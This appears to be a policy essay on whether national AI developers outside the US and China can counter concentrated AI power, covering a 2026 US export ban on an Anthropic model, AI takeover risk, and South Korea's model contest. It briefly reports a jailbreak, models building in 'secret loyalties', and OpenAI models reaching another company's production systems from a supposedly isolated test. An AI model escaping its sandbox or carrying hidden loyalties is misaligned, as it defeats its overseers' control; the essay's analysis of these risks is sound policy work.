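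The White House described the ban as a last resort. A senior official said that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, the ban did very little to limit what foreign attackers could do.

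The legal basis was odd for either purpose. Lutnick cited a rule meant to keep American products from military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. He also had to treat using a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

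Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the best argument for the government, which is that giving access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because rivals can distil the model from its answers. But the same export regulations let companies release compiled software to foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct its source code. If that does not count as releasing the source code, it is hard to see why providing a chatbot's answers should count as releasing the model. Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

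Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more willing to see a plausible legal basis but complains that the letter lacked standards and relied on disputed facts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the United States had no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of a frontier model, so officials used the blunt tools they had.

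The digital-rights group EFF thinks the real motive for the June order was to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, and the government had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Their request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the claim that they were interested only in Anthropic, though a request is much milder than a ban.

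The evidence fits a clumsy safety intervention, perhaps made harsher by hostility to Anthropic, better than coercion of allies. The controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards, with no reported concession from Britain, France or Canada. The ban also hurt American users, which a government targeting foreigners would have tried to avoid.

The motive matters for predicting the next cut-off. If officials were worried about safety, a clear review process with room for allies could make sudden bans rare, and governments would have less need for models of their own. The motive matters much less for judging how exposed a country is, because an order issued for good reasons stops a foreign hospital's work just as quickly. The episode showed that American officials can withdraw a model from the whole world in an afternoon, on a contested reading of the law, and that close allies cannot get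 an exemption when they ask. Customers kept Anthropic's older models, so how much a less advanced national model would have helped depends on which tasks needed the newest ones.

### When company and state power diverge or merge

A national champion can weaken a foreign company and still depend on that company's government. Mistral might force Anthropic to cut its prices in Europe, but the US government could still block exports of the chips for Mistral's new data centres.

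A guarantee from Washington would have the opposite weakness, because it would bind the American government but not necessarily its companies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models. But according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although it gave similar American bodies access. The export controls had ended more than two months earlier, so a promise from Washington not to impose them would not have changed that decision.

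Chinese open-weight models offer some protection against both American companies and the American government. But they create a new dependence on Beijing, which could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models. A country running a Chinese model on its own machines could then keep using it, though it would slowly fall behind.

Companies can also restrain their own governments. Anthropic's refusal to serve some military purposes was such a check, and the Pentagon responded by looking for other suppliers. Competition made that easier, because a government that can choose among several capable developers loses little when one refuses. Measures that weaken a dominant company may therefore strengthen its home government.

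By the summer of 2026 the American government and American AI companies were working more closely. The administration had proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI it buys for all lawful purposes. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. OpenAI had shared its list of first customers with officials. The companies are not state-owned, and they still compete, sue and refuse requests. But a foreign customer that wants the newest model may now need approval from both the developer and Washington. A state-owned developer such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is tied to its government from the start.

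Closer cooperation could also make the next cut-off politically easier for the United States. In June the ban also cut off Americans, and the heads of Nvidia and Adobe were among those who pressed the administration to restore access. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Once a developer can reliably tell which users are American, a similar order would cut off only foreigners, who have far less influence in Washington.

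## The argument that more national developers make the world safer

A capable developer outside the United States would give foreign customers somewhere to turn when an American company or Washington refuses them. Supporters of national AI efforts often add that such developers would make the whole world safer, because nobody could then control advanced AI alone. That argument needs five premises:

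1. Concentrated control of advanced AI is a grave danger.
2. More independent developers reduce that danger.
3. State-backed developers in other countries are independent in the relevant way.
4. They can become capable enough in time.
5. The risks they add are smaller than the risk they remove.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. There are serious arguments for fearing concentrated power, and premises 4 and 5 depend on how far national models lag and what new developers might do wrong. The idea of a counterweight depends on premises 2 and 3, which are that having more developers helps and that national developers count towards the total.

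### Who argues for national developers

Most people who call for national developers are thinking of their own country's exposure. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, made one of the fullest cases in his October 2026 essay "Build or surrender". He was answering a view that had become popular in Brussels. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, leans towards spreading the use of AI rather than building frontier models (Cornelißen, *Mistral-Chef*, 2026). Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal-software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier developer unrealistic.

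Mensch replied that Europe had made this mistake before. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026) reports his estimate that European companies pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year, which exceeds the EU's annual budget. He expects dependence on AI to be worse. Nobody owns the open protocols that the internet runs on, but a model's owner can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw it, as European users found in June. Constantin's *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026) quotes Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agreeing that "we need our own models", and Mensch warning that Europe would otherwise get "leftovers".

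Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron has made a similar point, warning that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. They also describe a joint statement of 24 July 2026 that comes closer to the general argument. In it, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others warned that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one fault or decision can affect everyone, and nobody outside the companies that make the models can examine them for problems. The signatories proposed open weights as the remedy, but open-weight models need not come from national developers. The leading closed-model companies did not sign.

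Mensch also has a commercial interest in this argument. In July he urged businesses to leave closed providers, which he said keep customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observed that this pitch steers them to Mistral. Shortly before Mensch's October essay, one of Mistral's customers had replaced its models with the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. That customer gained the power to refuse American terms without relying on a European developer. Huxiu gives the usual answer that somebody else still decides whether the next version appears, how good it is and under what licence.

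These are good reasons for Europe to want a developer. They don't establish that anybody outside Europe would be safer.

### Would one project be safer than several?

The most careful analysis of whether having more developers makes the world safer is about American companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe as a rough research note, compares keeping several Western AGI projects with centralizing the work. Some policy proposals would centralize it by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader.

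A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. The gain might be small, because teams inside one project can also compete and because regulation could slow several projects at once. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reasons to scrutinise rivals' systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

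How hard the United States and China race depends largely on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead has time to pause at the dangerous stage between human-level and superintelligent AI. Pooling all Western compute in one project might ease the pressure by lengthening the lead. But China might pool its own compute in response, try harder to steal model weights or blockade Taiwan. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop. Hadshar and Davidson cannot say whether pooling would ease or intensify the race overall.

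They are almost as unsure about information security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and probably the government's best security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might start earlier and be more serious. If it grew large enough, its many staff and buildings could give attackers more openings than several small projects would. They think a merger is more likely to keep model weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

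Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single AI project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would face no rival with the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, so it could more easily build secret loyalties into its models. It would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, and the rest of the world would have to use worse ones. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited attention could work more closely with one project than with several. Lawmakers could write market mechanisms and oversight into the project's design, but Hadshar and Davidson think such rules are weaker than competition, because a powerful project could abandon a policy more easily than it could get rid of its competitors.

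They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but guess that centralizing is probably harmful. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. In their view, a merger isn't inevitable even if training becomes very expensive, because a market whose revenue is more than double the cost of training has room for a second project.

### The reply from AI takeover

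In the note, Hadshar and Davidson give little weight to the risk of AI systems themselves taking control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and acknowledge that they have not modelled how this risk trades off against power concentration.

Critics replied that the conclusion depends on that estimate. Which humans hold power matters only if humans stay in control of their AI systems, and each additional project is another chance to build a system that escapes control. Critics also doubted that a government could secure many projects as well as one, because a thief would need to breach only the least secure project.

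A toy calculation shows how much the estimate matters. Let *t* be the chance that AI escapes human control and *c* the chance that, if it does not, a small group uses it to seize power permanently. The total risk is

*t* + (1 − *t*)*c*.

Suppose that centralizing cuts *t* by a quarter and doubles *c* from 5 to 10 percent. If *t* starts at 8 percent, the total risk is 12.6 percent with several projects and 15.4 percent with one. If *t* starts at 40 percent, the total is 43 percent with several projects and 37 percent with one. A single project has the lower total risk only when *t* starts above about 18 percent.

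These inputs are invented, and Hadshar and Davidson would dispute the figure of a quarter, because they expect centralizing to do little to prevent a takeover. If it does nothing, having several projects is the better option at any value of *t*. So the disagreement is about how likely a takeover is and whether having fewer projects makes one less likely. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely and that fewer projects would help prevent it should reject premise 2, even if they accept that concentrated power is dangerous.

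### From several companies to several countries

Hadshar and Davidson mostly use "Western" to mean American. They expect a merger of Western projects in several countries to bring larger benefits, because governments struggle to regulate a race across borders. They also expect larger harms, because the merger would concentrate power more.

The argument about power is stronger when the developers are in different countries. American developers all answer to the same president, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. The US government cannot give orders to the staff of a developer in Paris or Seoul. With access to an American model and enough skill, those staff could look for secret loyalties in it and publish what they find when American companies might keep quiet.

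The note's reassurances apply less well to developers in different countries. Hadshar and Davidson are relaxed about racing and security largely because one government could regulate all the projects and pay for or require strong protection. No government can do that for developers in Riyadh, Seoul and Paris at once. Their remedies for a runaway leader have the same weakness. They suggest, for example, making the leader sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Congress could require an American company to do this for its American rivals, but South Korea could not.

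Their comparison is also between one project and several, but the United States and China already have several developers each. A second developer would end a monopoly, but a ninth or tenth adds little just by existing. The value of a national developer therefore comes mainly from adding a third government whose consent the other two do not control.

### Independent of whom?

A developer can be independent of one party but heavily dependent on another. Mistral is probably the strongest candidate for a European counterweight, and its independence varies considerably across capital, chips, cloud, data and law.

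Mistral has private owners and raises money on the markets. Developers far behind the leaders find this harder because they win too small a share of the revenue to cover the cost of training. Many therefore rely on public money, which makes them dependent on their own governments instead of foreign investors. Foreign partners are still common. Woodward and Rogoyski report from the April 2026 CNAS index that about 70 percent of the national projects tracked had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. India's government-backed developers will be able to use a new supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates paid for and that runs on American chips.

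Chips are the weakest point for nearly everyone. Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to 葉 (2026), in *歐洲搶 AI 主權 Mistral AI峰會成法國算力保衛戰起點*. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, likewise found that the company is chasing the frontier with American technology. The EU's planned "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 processors each, will import theirs too. The US government has already drafted a way to use this dependence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips, gave countries under arms embargoes almost no access, and capped imported computing power for everyone else, including some American allies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before its main parts took effect, but the law that allowed it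 is still in force.

Mistral is more independent in cloud computing and data. It is building its own data centres near Paris, and customers can run its models on their own machines. European officials worry about the American CLOUD Act, which can oblige American companies to hand over data they store abroad. A bank that runs a Mistral model on its own servers avoids that risk, and 葉 names the shipping group CMA CGM and the bank BNP Paribas among the large French companies working with Mistral partly to keep control of their data. Many other governments have reduced their dependence on American technology less than they hoped. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, CNAS concluded that building national data centres mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

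Mistral also has a much stronger legal position than an American company. The Commerce Secretary's June letter could bind Anthropic, but he could not have sent Mistral the same order about a French model. However, a government can attach conditions to the chips it lets a country buy. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Mistral must also obey French law, so a Moroccan hospital that switched from Anthropic to Mistral would be subject to the French government's decisions instead of the American government's.

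The hospital gains more by keeping both suppliers. Suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of cutting it off in any year. Adding a second, unrelated supplier would reduce the hospital's chance of losing all access from 10 percent to 1 percent. If half of all American cut-offs also stopped Mistral through its chip supply, that chance would be 5.5 percent, and the second supplier would provide only half the benefit. Assuming that half would stop Mistral is probably too pessimistic for a short dispute, because chips Mistral already owns would keep working, but it may be about right for one lasting several years.

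Premise 3 therefore holds well against a foreign company and for a while against the American government. It fails against the developer's own government and for developers that rent machines from American cloud companies. Independence also makes no difference if a country is unwilling to use it. For example, South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence, and could hesitate to publish damaging findings about an American model even if no law prevented them.

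### The lesson of Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski present GPS as a precedent for countries duplicating a technology because they do not trust its owner. GPS is also the best historical evidence that a rival can improve a dominant supplier's behaviour.

During the 1991 Gulf War the United States limited civilian GPS accuracy to roughly 100 metres, according to Inside GNSS's *Europe Decides to Build Up its Own Global Satellite Navigation System*. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* says Europe needed its own system because the military operators of GPS and its Russian equivalent gave no guarantee of uninterrupted service. France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal". Lewis's *Galileo and GPS* (2004) puts the chance of Washington shutting off GPS for Europe at nil, and reports that Americans therefore suspected Europe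 of having a commercial motive or wanting some control over the US military. In December 2001 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to all 15 EU defence ministers to object. The EU went ahead in March 2002 after Germany dropped its opposition (Aviation Today, 2002).

By then a credible plan for a rival system had already helped to improve the civilian GPS signal for everyone. President Clinton had promised in 1996 to end the deliberate degradation of that signal by 2006. The White House ended it in May 2000, partly because commercial users wanted a better signal and partly, Lewis writes, because officials feared that keeping it would encourage other countries to build their own systems. Europe did not launch its first Galileo test satellite until December 2005, more than five years later.

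In the negotiations that followed, American officials gave up on stopping Galileo and settled for making it compatible with GPS. The 2004 agreement let one receiver use both systems. Studies projected that this would improve accuracy by 25 to 40 percent in places such as city streets, where buildings weaken the signal. Two years later the United States adopted a common signal design that had come from European engineers, according to Inside GNSS's *Signal Design, International Diplomacy and the Birth of MBOC*.

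Europe also made a concession by shifting its signals so that the American military could jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming its own GPS signal (AIN, *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS*, 2007). Galileo therefore protects Europeans from a remote switch-off, but not from jamming by the American military.

National AI models are a harder case than Galileo for two reasons. A navigation system accurate to about a metre remains useful for decades, while a language model can fall behind within months. European companies could also build Galileo's satellites and atomic clocks themselves, although the first two test satellites were launched from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. No European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. Washington took Galileo seriously because it believed that Europe would finish the system and that it would work better than GPS. A national AI programme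 has to be about as credible to have the same effect.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have long debated whether it can be safer for more states to hold a dangerous technology. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or a rapid one. He reasoned that nuclear weapons make the destruction of war so obvious that leaders avoid it. They also make it hard to miscalculate, because an attacker has reason enough to stop whether it expects to lose one city or ten.

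On this view, a small arsenal is enough because a nuclear state needs only to punish an attacker, not match it. Waltz quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie: "Weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when newer types appear. Waltz wrote that Britain kept its nuclear force, and France built one, because they doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe. Their weapons reduced their dependence on Washington without ending it. Both the motive and the result will sound familiar to Europeans after June 2026.

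Scott Sagan's reply, *More Will Be Worse*, points out that the organizations controlling nuclear weapons follow routines, pursue their own interests and make mistakes. Deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks while a rival is still building its force, each force can survive a first strike, and nobody launches by accident or without permission. Sagan argued that even the highly professional American military had trouble meeting these conditions. In 1954 the Air Force's chief of staff recommended attacking the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew, and President Eisenhower refused.

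Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, found the same danger in India. In 1986 and 1987 its army ran an exercise near Pakistan with an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Sagan cites a senior associate of the army chief and an Indian general's memoirs as evidence that the chief hoped to provoke a response that would justify destroying Pakistan's nuclear programme. The general wrote that the prime minister did not know of this aim. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, they fought for about two months in the mountains near Kargil. This counts against the claim that nuclear states never fight each other, but less against Waltz, who expected any fighting between them to stay limited. India kept its forces on its own side of the line of control.

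Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The same asymmetry applies to Premise 5 if one badly run AI project could cause a global catastrophe.

Waltz's reasoning transfers poorly to AI. A crude warhead deters even a power with far better ones, but AI models have to compete with each other in markets, in hacking and probably in war, and weaker ones often lose. Waltz also wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly. Seven states acquired them in 35 years, whereas by June 2026 governments had backed 21 projects that trained models from scratch, most begun within the previous three years or so. Most of those models pose little danger, which makes their rapid spread less alarming but also makes them poor counterweights.

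Sagan's points carry over better. A leading power that wants to stop a new rival in its early years can withhold chips instead of bombing anything. Developers with far more money and experience than any national programme have already lost control of what their models do. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in a test OpenAI believed was isolated. A less experienced developer would probably make such mistakes at least as often. The mistakes should do less harm while its models are weak, but they would do more as the developer became capable enough to serve as a counterweight, so progress on premise 4 makes premise 5 harder to defend.

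## How far national models are behind the leaders

The case for national developers assumes (premise 4) that they can become capable enough in time. CNAS judges that every national model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Whether they can catch up depends mostly on how much it costs to follow the leaders and how fast the leaders improve.

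### Why last year's model is affordable

The cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting only hardware and energy, has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski take this rate from Epoch AI, whose figure since 2016 is 2.4 times a year. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers also have to pay researchers and build the computing cluster first. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

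Any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Better training methods halve the compute needed about every eight months, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. They conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model".

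These rates give a rough price for following at a distance. Suppose the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor *g* each year, while the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor *a*. A developer that spends a share *s* of the leader's budget can then match the frontier as it stood *L* years ago, where

*L* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*ga*).

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If the leader's training budget also grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, matching last year's best model costs between a seventh and a tenth as much as training this year's. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is then 12 to 14 months behind.

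The lag stays the same only if the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's. If a government spends the same amount every year, its developer falls another five and a half to six and a half months behind each year. A developer funded by a single large grant therefore starts to lose ground at once.

The formula assumes that new training methods reach every developer. If the leaders kept all of theirs secret and the follower found none of its own, *a* would be 1, and the developer with a tenth of the budget would be 22 to 32 months behind. But the formula leaves out distillation, which lets a follower avoid some of the cost. The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study, so it may be out of date.

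### From months to capability

A year's lag matters little in a slow-moving technology and a great deal in a fast one. The best available measure of AI's speed is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organisation METR that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A model that is *L* months behind therefore handles tasks that are shorter by a factor of

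2^(*L*/3.6).

The longest horizon they found among public models was 27 hours. The table applies the formula to a leader at that level.

| Lag in months | Factor | Time horizon of the trailing model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 18 | 32 | 50 minutes |
| 24 | 100 | 16 minutes |

As a check, the formula gives about 35 minutes for the frontier in March 2025, 20 months earlier. METR measured about an hour at the time, on an older set of tasks, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude but somewhat low.

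The calculation assumes that the trailing model matches the frontier model of *L* months ago on every task, that the doubling time stays constant, and that METR's tasks, which are largely software, represent other work. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

The doubling time might shorten. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI now does part of the research. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a 12-month lag would mean a 100-fold gap instead of a 10-fold one. A national developer with weaker models gets less help from AI in its research. It may also learn less from the leaders, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could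 speed up other developers.

Progress on real work may also be much slower than the tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the leader's and the follower's horizons were overstated equally, the ratio between them would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and slower growth would make the ratio smaller for a given lag. If horizons on real work double only every 7.2 months, the leader's horizon is about three times that of a model a year behind.

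Completing tasks ten times as long doesn't make a model ten times better, either. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. Time horizons and benchmark scores are related to capability, but equal increases in them need not mean equal increases in capability. The lag in months is therefore more reliable than the factor derived from it.

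### South Korea's contest

South Korea's attempt to catch up is the most closely documented. In June 2025 it began a contest for a national model, with a target of 95 percent of the leaders' performance. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifteen consortiums applied and that the science ministry chose five in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months and pass that team's resources to the others until two were left.

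For the first round the government rented computing power equivalent to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and shared it among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole government budget at about $350 million. Anthropic raised 186 times as much in one funding round in May 2026.

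In January 2026 NC AI finished last, and the ministry disqualified Naver as well. Naver's model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen models. The company answered that these were separate networks that it could replace at any time. The ministry decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could borrow a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. It then held an extra selection to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up about a year old.

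The four remaining teams released new models in July, and the ministry announced its decision on 18 August. The assessment included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Team | Index score, August 2026 | Share of Motif's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | 47 | 100% | eliminated |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 | 79% | advanced |
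| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 74% | advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 66% | advanced |

Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. That ranking is the fairest comparison with the leaders, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index between versions, so later scores cannot be compared directly with those from August. Motif 3 reached 95 percent of the top score only if the best model scored 49.5 or less. The three teams that advanced all scored below 95 percent of Motif 3's score.

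Lewis's point about scales also applies to the target. A model with 95 percent of the leader's index score might lack the abilities that make the leader valuable, if only a few of the tests measure them.

Motif's elimination followed from the scoring. The ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. The index supplied 25 of the benchmark points. According to Lee, Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four, as it would if each index score were multiplied by a quarter. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on experts' assessments and 5 on users' ratings, so a team could gain 4 points on benchmarks and still lose up to 7.4 in the other two categories.

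Motif asked for the detailed scores and asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, but said it did not want its place back. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria, which it had changed after the first round to give more weight to usability. For example, SK Telecom earned credit for large-scale commercial use, and Upstage for its links with the web portal Daum and a Korean chipmaker. These criteria are sensible for choosing a model for offices and factories but poor for chasing the frontier, because they removed the team that had come closest to it.

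Bae, the science minister, asked that month whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of the leading models would have grown about fifteenfold between the contest's launch and the second verdict.

### Ten thousand chips

The government is responding with the separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier project, which will start in March 2027 with ten times the contest's budget. Nam reports that 3.9 trillion won will pay for the 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Companies that join must match the state's investment. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the contest's participants had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources in this way.

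The contest will continue, and its two winners can either join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programmes can last. He told Lee that companies and public bodies will probably use the frontier-level model once South Korea has one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was blunter in opposing the change. He blamed the government's strategy and pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, according to Nam.

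An order of 10,000 chips is large for a government but small for a leading developer. Woodward and Rogoyski put Colossus 2, the largest American cluster they describe, at about 550,000 current-generation accelerators, and its owner, SpaceXAI, plans to reach a million.

| Cluster or purchase | Chips | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's training run for A.X K1 | 1,536 | 0.3% |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | over 4,000 | 0.7% |
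| South Korea's frontier project, from 2027 | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| Mistral's debt-financed purchase | 13,800 | 2.5% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 18% |
| Colossus 2 | about 550,000 | 100% |

The Vera Rubin chips are a newer generation than most. But even if each one did five times the work of a chip in Colossus 2, the South Korean project would have only an eleventh of Colossus 2's capacity.

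Private companies will add far more. Nvidia has agreed to deploy up to 260,000 chips in South Korea, nearly half as many as in Colossus 2, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). But those chips will be spread over several companies with other uses for them. And when Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned, the science minister had to confirm that the supply was still coming.

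The frontier project's goal of competing with the leading Chinese open models is more realistic than parity with the Americans, but reaching it would still leave a gap, at least in some fields. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 real flaws in browser software, the best closed models managed to run code of their choosing on about 20 and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them.

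### What other countries spend

CNAS found in August that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed spending on national AI, and that the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals include announced funding as well as money already spent, so they overstate what governments have built.

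The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, a very large sum for a country of its size. But much of it pays for data centres and foreign holdings, and the country's Falcon models are not at the frontier. Japan also spends heavily, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe its aim as a selective fallback. SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build large models.

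India has 11 national AI projects, more than any other country, and presented two domestic models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. It judges them by how well they serve Indian languages, schools and clinics. France relies on Mistral for large models, and its public machines are tiny by comparison. The new AI section of its Adastra supercomputer cost €25 million and has 112 accelerators. Switzerland accepted a less capable model, Apertus, in exchange for control.

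American companies planned at least $650 billion of AI-related capital spending in a single year, while Europe has announced about $47 billion for AI infrastructure, according to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Europe would have to spend about 14 times what it has announced to match that year's American total.

Much of what other governments spend goes back to American suppliers. The share of national projects in the CNAS index with a foreign partner fell from about 70 to 63 percent between April and August. An American company takes part in four-fifths of these partnered projects, or about half of all tracked projects. About half of the projects added since January list no foreign partner. That may be a real shift away from foreign partners, but a project can run on Nvidia chips without listing Nvidia as a partner. CNAS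 finds it hard to imagine any national compute project outside China doing without American technology entirely in the near term.

Some countries are replacing one dependence with another by turning to Chinese developers. National projects rarely used Chinese models before 2025. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE now have projects that build on Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with direct help from the Chinese developer 01.AI.

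### Steel and the sceptics

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They add that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' know-how. They think frontier training is out of reach for a country starting with little, which would do better to spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on running, testing and adapting other people's models.

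Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, go further and call control of the whole AI stack structurally infeasible for almost any country. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means spreading the most dangerous dependencies over several suppliers. Their report comes from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, both of which take donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies that sell what national programmes would replace. Their conclusion is still sound, but lacking control of the whole stack does not by itself prevent a country from matching the leaders. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and still has the best models. The case against parity rests on the cost of training and the shortage of chips and skilled people.

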